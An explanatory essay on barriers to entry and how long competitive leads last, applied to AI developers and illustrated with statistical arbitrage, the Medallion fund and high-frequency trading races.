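# Ease of entry and winner-take-all markets: when a company or an AI developer pulls far ahead

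## The question: does easy entry keep leads small?

In economics, entry means starting to compete in a particular market. Economists generally expect easy entry to hold profits down. When firms in a market earn more than they need to stay in business, newcomers enter and push prices down until the extra profit is gone. The same reasoning applies to how far one competitor can pull ahead. If thousands of rivals can take a good opportunity, one of them has probably taken it already, and whoever finds a new one will not have it alone for long. The finder may keep it for months or years if only a handful of rivals are able to take it.

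This matters for artificial intelligence because the world has a great many companies and very few AI developers, meaning organisations that train their own general-purpose AI models. One argument, which builds on a comparison familiar from debates about AI risk, concludes that an AI developer could get further ahead than companies usually do. It runs like this:

1. To get far ahead, a competitor needs an opportunity that others have not already taken.
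2. The more rivals are able to take an opportunity, the sooner one of them does.
3. Companies are numerous and easy to found, so opportunities open to companies go quickly and no company gains a large and lasting lead.
4. AI developers are few, because building the strongest AI may take scarce skill and a great deal of compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run their models.
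5. So an AI developer can get further ahead of its rivals than a company can.

Each step is plausible, but the contrast between companies and AI developers is weaker than it looks. Most AI developers are companies, and anyone can found another, but a new founder cannot easily train a model as good as the best ones. Many older industries are also hard to enter. A person can register a company in a few days, but building passenger jets to sell is far harder. The relevant number is therefore how many rivals could take a particular opportunity, and the total number of companies in the world is a poor guide to it. Having few rivals also makes a large lead possible without guaranteeing one. Two firms with a market to themselves may stay level for decades if neither is much better than the other.

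### Barriers to entry

Broadly defined, a barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that a newcomer must overcome before it can compete with those already in the market. Economists have argued for decades over narrower definitions. *What Is a Barrier to Entry?* (Albrecht, 2023) points out that many textbooks use barriers to entry to explain monopoly, and that Greg Mankiw's calls them the fundamental cause.

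McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the confusion to a disagreement between two economists, Joe Bain and George Stigler. In 1956, Bain defined a barrier as an advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms, and he counted economies of scale and large capital requirements as barriers. In 1968, Stigler defined it more strictly, as a cost that new firms must bear but established firms do not.

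Suppose a competitive AI model costs $1 billion to train (an invented figure). If the leader also paid $1 billion, Stigler would see no barrier to entry. Bain would see one if the leader could keep charging high prices without attracting new competitors. American courts have ruled both ways. McAfee and Mialon cite a 1984 ruling in a case against AT&T that treated large capital outlays as an important barrier, and a 1986 ruling that applied Stigler's test to health insurance and found no barrier.

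Stigler's test is clear, but it can give strange answers. Carlton (2004), in *Why Barriers to Entry are Barriers to Understanding*, imagines a government that allows only 100 firms into an industry and sells the licences on an open market. Every firm pays the going price for its licence, so by Stigler's definition there is no barrier, even though a 101st firm cannot get in.

For the study of leads, how long a cost delays entry seems more important than who else has paid it. McAfee and Mialon call a cost an "antitrust" barrier if it delays entry and leaves society worse off than if the newcomer had entered at once. One of their examples combines uncertainty with sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Suppose a newcomer must sink $5 million into a market that is equally likely to be worth $12 million to it or nothing. Entering now is worth $1 million on average. If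 the newcomer waits until it knows which market it faces, it enters only in the good case and makes $7 million there, for an average of $3.5 million. Unless the delay itself costs more than $2.5 million, waiting is the better choice, and the firm already in the market has it to itself in the meantime, even though nobody has shut the newcomer out.

### What counts as a lead

A lead is how far the first competitor is ahead of the second. It has a size, measured in quality, profit or market share, and a duration. The size of a lead does not determine how long it lasts. One firm might earn ten times as much as its nearest rival for a week, while another earns 2% more for thirty years.

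Carlton's main complaint about the idea of barriers to entry is that it leaves out time. Economists ask whether newcomers will bring down a high price in the long run, but that may take so long that only the high profits earned in the meantime matter in practice. If a merger raised prices by 10%, Carlton would ask how much of that rise entry would reverse within two years, or within five. Similarly, the US merger guidelines of the time gave weight to entry only if it was quick (within two years, for example) and large enough to stop prices from rising. The claim that "nobody stays ahead for ever" would fail that test because it is true of almost every market and includes no timeframe.

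The size of a lead depends on whether one measures quality or income. In a winner-take-all market, being slightly better than rivals brings most or all of the reward. A runner who is 1% faster than the others in a race for a single prize earns the whole prize, while an apple picker who picks 1% more apples earns only about 1% more. So a tiny lead in quality can bring an enormous lead in income, and easy entry does nothing to prevent that. If a thousand people enter the race, 999 of them still win nothing, though the larger field does make it harder for the same runner to win every year.

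Some people who worry about AI have had a far larger lead in mind. In 2014 Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 7*, led an online discussion of "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough for complete world domination. One estimate was that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction of the world's output. A billion dollars times 10,000 is $10 trillion, well below what the world produced in a year even then. An AI developer could be far ahead of its rivals and still be nowhere near able to dominate the world.

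### How long an opportunity stays open

Suppose one firm has found an opportunity and *n* rivals are still looking for it, each with a chance *h* of finding it in any month. Together they find it at a rate of *nh* a month, so the first firm has it alone for an average of 1/(*nh*) months.

The following figures are hypothetical. With 1,000 rivals and a rate of 1% a month, *nh* is 10, and the finder has a tenth of a month, or about three days. With four rivals and a rate of 5% a month, *nh* is 0.2, and the finder has five months. The opportunity lasts 50 times as long in the smaller market, even though each rival there finds it at five times the rate. If the opportunity earns $1 million a month, the finder makes about $100,000 in the larger market before a rival arrives, and $5 million in the smaller one.

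These are averages, and individual outcomes vary widely by chance. The probability that the finder is still alone after *t* months is e^(−*nht*). With four rivals, the finder has about a 9% chance of staying alone for a full year. With a thousand, the chance of staying alone for even one month is roughly 1 in 22,000.

The formula assumes that the rivals search independently and at a steady rate, and that each can use what it finds. Real rivals watch each other, and news that one has succeeded may make the others search harder, which shortens the lead. The formula also treats the lead as over when the first rival arrives, though the finder may still be earning very well then because it has only one competitor.

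Having many rivals does not shorten a lead when they all lack the same input. If an opportunity requires a machine that only one supplier makes, and the supplier has no more to sell for two years, the finder has two years alone, even if a thousand rivals know exactly what to do. More rivals shorten a lead only to the extent that different things hold them up, and a shortage of skilled people or compute could hold up all of them at once. Judging how long a lead will last therefore requires knowing what the competitors lack as well as how many there are.

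### How many firms a market can hold

One simple way to explain the number of rivals in a market is the free-entry condition, under which firms keep entering as long as the next one can expect to earn back its entry cost. Entry is "free" in the sense that any firm willing to spend that amount may enter, even if the amount is large. If firms share a total profit *P* equally, before entry costs, and each must spend *F* to enter, the market has room for about *P*/*F* firms. With $100 million of profit and an entry cost of $5 million, there is room for 20 firms, each of which earns $5 million and just breaks even. A 21st firm would reduce every share to about $4.8 million, and all of them would lose money.

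Combining the two formulas strengthens the argument about AI. If the entry cost rises from $5 million to $20 million, the market holds five firms instead of 20, so each firm has four rivals instead of 19. If each rival finds new opportunities at a rate of 5% a month, a firm keeps a discovery to itself for five months instead of about one.

Carlton draws on the work of the economist John Sutton to give reasons for caution here. Total profit is not a fixed sum, because it depends on how hard the firms compete. Suppose the same industry exists in two countries, and firms compete in one but run a cartel that any newcomer may join in the other. The country with the cartel has higher prices, which support more firms. In the example above, if fierce competition cuts total profit from $100 million to $40 million, the market supports only eight firms instead of 20. A small number of competitors can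 therefore be a sign of intense rivalry, so the small number of AI developers does not by itself show that leads are large.

The entry cost can also rise as the market grows. Firms often compete by spending more on research, new products or advertising, so a growing market may bring higher spending instead of more firms. If total profit rises tenfold to $1 billion, but every firm must now spend $50 million to keep up, the market still has room for 20 firms. Carlton expects this kind of competition particularly in industries that depend on investment and new products, and AI development looks like one of them.

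### Whether AI is a special case

Economists call a technology general-purpose if most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which gives the steam engine, the electric motor and computers as likely examples. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, puts AI in the same class. The essay adds that AI systems cost a great deal to develop and little to copy, and that they often get better with data and use, which could strengthen the firms already ahead and concentrate the market. By the free-entry formula, these features have opposite effects on the number of firms. Demand from every industry makes the expected total profit very large, which should attract more entrants, but the high cost of development keeps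 the number down, and the definition of a general-purpose technology doesn't determine which effect is larger.

In *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier discussion in the series that Grace led, one commenter doubted that AI developers have any large opportunities left that nobody has taken. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI might leap ahead by reading the internet at great speed or by running on much more hardware. The commenter replied that developers would surely have used such easy improvements on the way to human level. Another participant suggested that a weaker AI may be unable to read with understanding, so the opportunity opens only once the AI passes some threshold, but conceded that one then has to explain why the ability should arrive so suddenly. Christiano argued similarly in the later thread that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive lead, especially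 if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Both formulas also leave out the possibility that taking one opportunity makes a competitor better at taking the next. Sytsma (2026) models this in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The model tracks the gaps between two rival economies in technology, hardware and how widely they use AI. Two patterns recur across thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In one, the follower imitates and invests, and the early lead fades. In the other, the leader's wider use of AI brings in data and income, which it uses to build better models and add hardware, and a modest lead grows into dominance. The second pattern does not require an AI that improves itself. However, the model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, and it compares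 whole economies, so its results apply only loosely to competing developers. They are better evidence that a self-reinforcing lead is possible than that one is likely.

Real markets can help narrow down the answer. Statistical arbitrage (trading many securities at once on small price patterns that past data suggest will reverse or repeat) is crowded, while very few companies make the most advanced chips. High-speed trading and companies in general offer further comparisons. The AI cases are the leading language models since 2023, the developers who follow them, the firms that tried to join the leaders by spending money, and the use of AI to do AI research. Four questions apply to each case: who could enter, what was scarce, how large the lead became, and how long it lasted.

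## Statistical arbitrage: how entry wears away a trading profit

Few businesses that can earn large sums are as easy to enter as statistical arbitrage. A newcomer needs price data, computers, some people who are good at statistics, and money to trade with, but no factory or customers. If easy entry keeps leads small, leads in statistical arbitrage should be small.

### How pairs trading works

The simplest version is pairs trading, which has four steps:

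1. Choose two shares whose prices have moved closely together, such as those of two similar oil companies.
2. Wait until the gap between the two prices is unusually wide.
3. Buy the share that has become cheap and sell the dear one short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later to return it.
4. When the gap narrows, close both positions.

Suppose shares A and B have traded at nearly the same price for a year, and the gap between them has rarely reached $2. One day A stands at $50 and B at $48. A trader sells 240 borrowed shares of A for $12,000 and buys 250 shares of B for the same amount. Two weeks later both stand at $49. The trader makes $240 on A and $250 on B, a total of $490. If trading costs are 0.2% of the value of each of the four purchases and sales, they come to about $96, and the trader keeps about $394.

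The trader doesn't need to know which price was wrong or where the market is heading. If the whole market had fallen and the two shares had met at $44, the trader would have gained $1,440 on A and lost $1,000 on B, for a profit of $440 before costs. The trader loses money if the gap keeps growing. With A at $51 and B at $46, the trader would have lost $740.

Competition reduces the profit because traders who buy B push its price up and traders who sell A push its price down, so the gap closes sooner and never gets as wide. If rivals start trading once the gap reaches $1, the same trade earns about $245 before costs and $150 after them. If they start at 40 cents, it earns about $98, and costs use up nearly all of it.

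### From one bank to a crowded field

Pairs trading began at the investment bank Morgan Stanley in the early 1980s. Gerry Bamberger, a programmer there, noticed that a large trade in one share often moved its price away from a similar company's, and that the price then tended to come back. Nunzio Tartaglia, who took over the group in the mid-1980s, hired physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The group reportedly made $50 million in 1987, but two poor years followed and the bank closed it in 1989.

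By then people had taken the idea to other firms. Bamberger had left to trade with Edward Thorp, a mathematician who ran a hedge fund (a private investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions). David Shaw, a computer scientist at the bank, had left to found his own hedge fund, D. E. Shaw. Many more quantitative funds followed, including the Chinese fund from which the AI developer DeepSeek later grew.

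Computing power was not much of a barrier, at least in later years. *The profitability of pairs trading strategies* (Rad, Low and Faff, 2016) estimates the computing time an elaborate version of the method would have needed in 2014. An average day's data covered 2,377 US shares, which make about 2.8 million possible pairs. Fitting a statistical model to every pair would have taken one processor core 345 hours, but 70 cores could have finished in five hours, in time for the next morning's trading.

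### How far the profits fell

In *Pairs Trading*, Gatev, Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst (2006) tested the method on daily US share prices from 1962 to 2002. They paired shares whose prices had moved most closely together over a year. Over the next six months, they opened a trade whenever the gap between a pair's prices exceeded twice its standard deviation, a measure of how much the gap normally varied. The portfolios earned excess returns of up to 11% a year, typically more than a cautious estimate of trading costs.

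Most of that profit came early. Do and Faff (2010), in *Does Simple Pairs Trading Still Work?*, extended the data to June 2009 and found that the 20 best-matched pairs earned 0.86% a month from 1962 to 1988, 0.37% from 1989 to 2002, and 0.24% from 2003 on. Rad and colleagues note that a later study by Do and Faff, which included trading costs, found the method largely unprofitable after 2002.

The plain version of the method stopped making money about twenty years after Bamberger's discovery. That is much longer than the few days that the simple formula in the previous section gives for a market with a thousand rivals. But no single firm's lead lasted nearly that long. Morgan Stanley had the method largely to itself for only a few of those years.

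Do and Faff attribute up to 70% of the decline to rising risk rather than competition. A promising trade can lose money because two similar companies really have grown apart, because other investors push their prices further apart, or because rival arbitrageurs are slow to join in and close the gap. Do and Faff also found that pairs trading did unusually well in the market slumps of 2000–02 and 2007–09, so the decline was far from steady.

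More complicated methods earned less when Rad and colleagues compared three versions of the strategy on US shares from 1962 to 2014. The simplest earned 0.38% a month after costs. A version that models the long-run relation between two prices earned 0.33%. The most elaborate, which allows two shares to move together more closely in some conditions than in others, earned 0.05%. However, its trading opportunities held up after 2009, while those of the two simpler methods became much rarer. One possible explanation is that other traders had taken the easy opportunities and left the difficult ones, which were worth little.

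Academic research offers a cleaner test, because a publication date marks roughly when a profitable pattern becomes common knowledge. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics of companies or shares that researchers had used to predict returns. Many of these patterns play out more slowly than a pairs trade. For each characteristic, McLean and Pontiff tracked a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares predicted to do best and sold short the fifth predicted to do worst. They compared the returns over three periods: the years that the original researchers had studied, the years between the end of those data and publication, and the years after publication.

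The average pattern earned 0.58% a month in the original data. Its return was 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Part of the 26% drop reflects luck, because a researcher who tries enough ideas will find some that worked in the past by chance, and those fail on new data whether or not anyone trades on them. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern from the publication. Trading in the affected shares rose after publication, which supports this explanation, and returns fell most where the shares were easy and cheap to trade.

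Luck of this kind can be a large part of an apparent decline. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) reports that investment strategies returned an average of 4.1% a year in tests on past data and 1.0% in the first live year. Part of that drop comes from how strategies are selected, since one picked after a good run will tend to look worse afterwards even if no rival has copied it.

In McLean and Pontiff's data, which cover an average of 13 years after publication, the patterns still earned 42% of their original return before trading costs, even though anyone could read how they worked. The decline may also be mainly American. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, describes a 2020 study in which Jacobs and Müller examined 241 patterns in 39 stock markets and found a reliable fall after publication only in the United States. Perhaps fewer traders elsewhere were ready to act on the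 research, or acting on it cost more.

Some profits have disappeared. Trend-following traders bet that a recent price movement will continue, which is the opposite of the bet in pairs trading. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) tracks a fast version of trend-following from 1950 and finds essentially no cumulative profit since 2009. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by how much its returns vary, was historically between 1 and 2.5 but was statistically indistinguishable from zero after 2010.

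### August 2007: when the crowd sold together

Money kept flowing into statistical arbitrage while its profits shrank. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's worst-performing US stocks and sells short the best-performing ones. Before costs, its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Nobody could have earned the full 1995 return, because that required trading almost 4,800 stocks every day. Over roughly the same period, the average fund in two related categories of a hedge-fund database grew from $62 million to $229 million. Khandani and Lo attribute the falling return to this competition, as well as to better trading technology, calmer markets and the switch to quoting share prices in cents.

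Funds could keep their returns up by borrowing. Khandani and Lo calculated how large a fund's positions (shares bought plus shares sold short) would have to be, per dollar of its own capital, to match the strategy's average return in 1998.

| Year | Average daily return before costs | Positions needed per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | $2.00 |
| 2001 | 0.31% | $3.63 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | $3.04 |
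| 2006 | 0.15% | $7.76 |
| 2007 (to August) | 0.13% | $8.96 |

The simulated strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August 2007, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. A fund with $8 of positions per dollar of capital would have lost more than a quarter of its money in those three days. It would have gained 23.67% on Friday, and finished the week only 1.72% down if it had held its positions throughout. Many real funds had cut their positions by Thursday and missed much of the recovery. The press reported that some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds lost between 5% and 30% that month.

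Khandani and Lo suspect that at least one large fund sold its shares because it had to raise cash quickly, perhaps after losses on mortgages. Those sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also owned and pushed up the prices of shares they had sold short. The other funds lost money and reduced their positions to limit the risk, which moved prices further. The quick rebound fits this explanation, since bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records and call their account tentative. Their later study of transactions data, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), traced the main wave of selling to the morning of Monday 6 August.

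The same strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when a Russian default set off heavy losses at other kinds of hedge fund. By 2007 there were more funds using more borrowed money, and they held similar positions because they used similar data and methods. Entry had made the strategy less profitable and also riskier.

### Whether AI speeds up the decline

AI could make trading profits fade faster by helping more people find the same patterns, but few years of data are available to test this. The most direct evidence comes from hedge funds that use AI to predict prices. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) found that these funds did better than other hedge funds at first and then lost their advantage. According to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*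 (2026), the advantage was about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017 and indistinguishable from zero afterwards. Funds that had adopted AI early lost it too.

It's not clear that crowding was the cause. AI-driven funds held only about $12 billion in 2024, and the average correlation between the returns of two such funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds (0 means no relation and 1 means moving in perfect step). In an August 2025 draft of the same paper, AI-driven funds moved together more than others did, so this result depends on choices made in the analysis.

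Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model the crowding directly. In their model, the time a pattern takes to lose half its value is

*h* = ln 2 / (*θ* + *δ*),

where *θ* is the monthly rate at which the pattern would fade anyway and *δ* is the extra rate that AI traders add. They set *θ* at 0.012, which gives a half-life of about 58 months. With AI use at roughly its current level, the half-life drops to 18 months, which implies that *θ* and *δ* together come to about 0.039. These are results of a simulation, and they rest on the assumption that different AI systems make strongly correlated predictions. The low correlation among real AI-driven funds gives some reason to doubt that.

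The most suggestive market data come from Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*. They had OpenAI's language models judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company, then simulated buying or short-selling its shares accordingly. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang think the growing use of such models may explain the decline. However, ChatGPT can hardly account for the large drop between 2021 and 2022, because OpenAI released it only at the end of November 2022. The 2021 figure is also a short baseline, since it covers only one quarter.

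*Trading with the Devil* (2025) raises a similar doubt about TimesFM, a forecasting model from Google. The paper reports that the returns of a strategy based on TimesFM declined steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, with no sudden fall when the model was published. One might expect such a fall if traders had rushed to copy the strategy.

AI may also find new patterns as old ones stop working. *AlphaAgent* (2025) reports that in a five-year test on mid-sized Chinese companies, several well-known signals lost almost all their predictive power, while signals found by a language-model system kept theirs. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) describes an AI agent that earned abnormal daily returns, even though older patterns at that speed had stopped being profitable in the early 2000s. In both cases the researchers were testing their own strategies, and such results often shrink once other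 people trade on them. For now, the evidence that an advantage from AI wears off is stronger than the evidence that AI makes other advantages wear off faster.

### Why some profit remains

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why competition cannot remove trading profits completely. Gathering information costs money. If prices already reflected all of it, nobody could earn that money back, so nobody would gather any. Prices would then stop reflecting the information, and gathering it would pay again. The market settles where some traders do research and prices stay slightly wrong, by just enough to cover the cost of that research. As in other markets with free entry, the last trader to enter only breaks even, but a trader whose research is cheaper or better can still make a profit after costs.

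Jonathan Berk and Richard Green's *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004) examines who gets that profit. Suppose a fund manager can beat the market by 10 percentage points with a very small sum, but loses one point for every $100 million in the fund, because larger trades move prices more. The manager charges 5% a year. At $200 million, the fund beats the market by 8 points and its investors keep 3 after the fee, so other people put in money. At $500 million, the fund beats the market by only 5 points, the fee equals the entire gain, and money stops coming in. The manager is as skilled as before and collects $25 million a year, while the investors do no better than they would in a fund that tracks the market.

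In Berk and Green's model, then, ordinary returns for investors don't prove that the manager lacks skill. The example also shows that a strategy has a best size. With an extra $300 million, bringing it to $800 million, the fund would beat the market by 2 points, for a total gain of $16 million instead of $25 million.

### Medallion: high returns for three decades

The Medallion fund is the strongest counterexample to the view that leads in this market cannot last. It belongs to Renaissance Technologies, a US firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. The fund publishes no accounts, and the best-known figures come from the journalist Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). From 1988 to 2018, Medallion earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after them. In *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2020), the finance professor Bradford Cornell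 calculated that $100 growing at the fund's rate before fees would have become $398.7 million. The fund had no losing years before fees, and its returns did not fade as those of pairs trading did. Zuckerman's figure for 2018 is about 76% before fees, above the average for the whole period.

Some of this comes from borrowing. In 2014 a US Senate investigation described how Renaissance used option contracts with banks to trade with many times the money it had put up. If a fund holds $12 of positions per dollar of capital, a 5% gain on those positions is a 60% gain on its capital. But borrowing magnifies losses too, so it cannot explain three decades without a losing year.

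Skill and data are the most common explanations. Simons hired mathematicians, physicists and speech-recognition researchers instead of people from Wall Street, and the firm began collecting and cleaning old price records before most rivals saw their value. Both probably helped it get ahead. They are weaker explanations for why it stayed ahead, since other funds also hired scientists and bought data.

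Secrecy and pay seem to better explain how long the lead lasted. Morgan Stanley's method spread because the people who knew it left. Renaissance bound its staff with strict confidentiality agreements and sued two scientists who had gone to work for a rival. It also gave employees a strong reason to stay by letting them invest in Medallion, which returned 39% a year after fees and was closed to almost everyone else. In terms of the simple formula for how long an opportunity stays open, there were many rivals, but each had a very small chance of finding what Renaissance had found. The firm also kept looking for new patterns, so its record probably reflects a long series of discoveries, each of which may have worked for only a limited time. Outsiders cannot test any of these explanations properly because they cannot see the trades.

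Medallion's limited size is easier to judge. The fund stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993 and had returned nearly all outside money by 2005. It paid out profits to keep its capital around $10 billion. In Berk and Green's model, new money flows into a fund until its investors no longer beat the market. Renaissance refused that money, and its employees, who both managed the fund and invested in it, kept the gains.

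The same limit stopped Medallion from becoming dominant. At Cornell's rate, $10 million invested in 1988 would have become about $40 trillion by the end of 2018, more than all the shares listed in the United States were worth. The fund would have run out of mispriced shares long before that. Its actual capital was about 0.03% of the US stock market. A leader that can reinvest its profits at the same high rate will eventually overwhelm its rivals, but Medallion had to pay out most of its profits.

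Renaissance tried to use its skill on a larger scale by opening other funds to outside investors. These funds hold their positions for longer so that they can take in much more money. In 2020 one of the largest lost about a fifth of its value, while Medallion reportedly gained 76%.

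## High-speed trading: when being slightly faster wins the whole prize

Unlike Medallion, which knew things its rivals did not, high-speed trading firms often learn the same thing at almost the same moment, and the profit goes to whichever acts first. These firms, also known as high-frequency traders, use automated systems that can react to a price change within millionths of a second. Exchanges will sell any trading firm a direct feed of prices and space for its computers next to their own (colocation), so a newcomer with enough money can compete, though winning is much harder.

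### How a latency race works

Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response to it. A latency race starts when a price moves in one place and the matching price elsewhere is briefly out of date.

Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, and a dealer on the second is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00. Good news arrives, and buyers on the first exchange start bidding $10.01. Whoever takes the dealer's offer first can sell the shares on the first exchange for a profit of $10. Anyone who arrives later gets nothing. The dealer is racing too, and avoids the loss only if a message cancelling the offer reaches the second exchange before the first buy order.

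Exchanges process orders one at a time, so one order comes first even when firms react at the same instant with the same equipment. Usually one firm is slightly faster. Suppose firm A's orders take 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) to arrive on average, and firm B's take 105. If those times never varied, A would win every race. If each varies randomly, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 microseconds, A wins about 96% of races. With 1,000 races a day, each worth $10 to the winner, A makes about $9,600 a day and B makes about $400, although A is only about 5% faster.

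A can easily lose its lead. If B buys better equipment and cuts its average time to 99 microseconds, B wins about 64% of the races. A's income drops to about $3,600 a day, even though A is no slower than before.

### Shorter opportunities, same profit

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies the race to trade between Chicago and New York. A futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies trades in Chicago, and a fund that follows the same index trades in the New York area. Their prices move almost perfectly together from minute to minute but hardly move together over a thousandth of a second, because news takes time to travel between the markets.

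From 2005 to 2011, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 7. The median profit per opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points for each unit traded. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

Competition narrowed the price gaps in pairs trading, but in a latency race the size of the gap depends mainly on how far news has moved the first price. Faster traders close the gap sooner without making it smaller, and the winner still collects the whole amount.

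Firms have a reason to keep paying for small gains in speed, because being slightly faster can win the whole prize. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links, which send signals through the air, were soon faster.

### Who wins the races

Ordinary market records leave out the orders that arrived too late, which makes races hard to detect. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used the full message records of the London Stock Exchange, which include the exchange's replies to traders who had lost a race. The data cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages.

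The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first order to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays in the exchange's systems. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for a typical FTSE 100 share but accounted for about 22% of the value traded in the index.

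The top three firms won 54% of the races, and the top six won 82%. Around that time, the head of a high-speed trading firm in the US told one of the researchers that seven firms were in the "lead lap" there.

No firm dominated as firm A does in the example above. The most successful firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in 18%. The second won 18% and was the first loser in 27%. There was a large gap between the leading firms and everyone else, but the leaders were close enough to each other in speed that chance, or a better connection to the source of a particular piece of news, could decide which of them won a race.

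### How long the fastest firms stay ahead

A lead within one race lasts a few microseconds, but the same firms can keep winning for years. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2019) found in *Risk and return in high-frequency trading* that differences in relative speed explain much of the difference in performance between high-speed traders. Their 2017 draft gives detailed figures for 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014.

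After allowing for differences in how firms traded, those outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day in trading revenue, those ranked second to fifth earned about 26,300, and the fastest earned about 51,000. Once the researchers took rank into account, a firm's absolute speed had no statistically significant effect on its revenue. The fastest firms earned more in total because they got to more opportunities, but did not earn reliably more per krona traded.

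Faster firms might simply be better run, so Baron and colleagues also looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered a quicker connection. Firms that moved up the speed ranking improved their results more than firms that moved down. But only seven firms changed rank, so this is weak evidence that speed itself was the cause.

Firms had to keep getting faster to stay in front. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, and by then the rest of the top five had nearly caught up. A firm that still took about 62 microseconds in 2014 would have dropped well down the ranking.

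Even so, the firms that earned the most tended to keep earning the most. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was typically about 0.63 standard deviations above average in the next. Revenue stayed about as concentrated as it would be if three or four firms split it equally, with no clear trend over the five years. These figures measure revenue, so we can't tell from them how long any one firm stayed the fastest.

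New firms entered but had little effect on this pattern. In their first months of trading a share, they were slower than established firms and earned less. In the first month, their chance of giving up on any given day was 1.4 percentage points higher. Total industry revenue rose slightly over the period, which would be unexpected if new firms were competing the profits away.

Some trading firms have become very large. Jane Street, a US firm, reportedly took in $20.5 billion of net trading revenue in 2024, about twice as much as its rival Citadel Securities, and another $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone. But Jane Street trades many kinds of assets and often holds them for much longer than a race lasts, so its revenue is a poor guide to who wins latency races now. The London shares from 2015 may well be out of date.

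### Why a small difference can bring a large reward

The economist Sherwin Rosen gave the classic account of such rewards in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). He offered two reasons why a few performers earn enormous sums while others who are nearly as good earn little. First, customers consider lesser talent a poor substitute for greater talent. Several mediocre concerts don't add up to one excellent one. Second, the best performer can serve a very large audience with little extra effort, for example through recordings or broadcasts.

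Suppose a million people each want one recording of a song. They would pay up to $10 for the best singer's version and $9 for the second-best singer's, and copies cost nothing to make. Even if the second singer cuts the price almost to zero, the best singer can charge just under $1 more and sell to everyone, earning nearly $1 million while the other earns nothing. If both could only perform live in small halls, the best singer would soon run out of seats and the second would get the remaining customers. This winner-take-all effect is weaker wherever the cost of serving each additional customer rises quickly.

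A seller can win the whole market without earning a large income from it. In this example, the best singer makes every sale but gets only about a tenth of what the recordings are worth to listeners, because the second singer's version limits the price. If listeners valued the two versions only 10 cents apart, the best singer would still make every sale but would earn less than $100,000.

Trading software meets Rosen's second condition well, since a fast system can enter thousands of races a day at little extra cost. But a latency race rewards rank more strictly than the market for songs. The better singer earns less as the other catches up in quality, while a trading firm earns the same $10 whether it arrives one microsecond ahead of its rival or a thousand.

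### A large share of a small prize

The average London race was worth only about £2. In about a fifth of races, the winner was losing money on the trade one second later because the price had not moved enough to cover the cost of trading.

The total is larger because there are so many races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate it at about £60 million a year for British shares. If the most successful firm won 21% of races across the British market, and its races were worth the average amount, it would make about £13 million a year from them before costs. Their main worldwide estimate for shares is about $5 billion a year, within a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion that depends mostly on how close together two orders must arrive to count as a race. For comparison, Medallion's average return before fees would bring in $6.6 billion a year on capital of $10 billion, so one fund with a secret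 could earn more than all the winners of these races combined.

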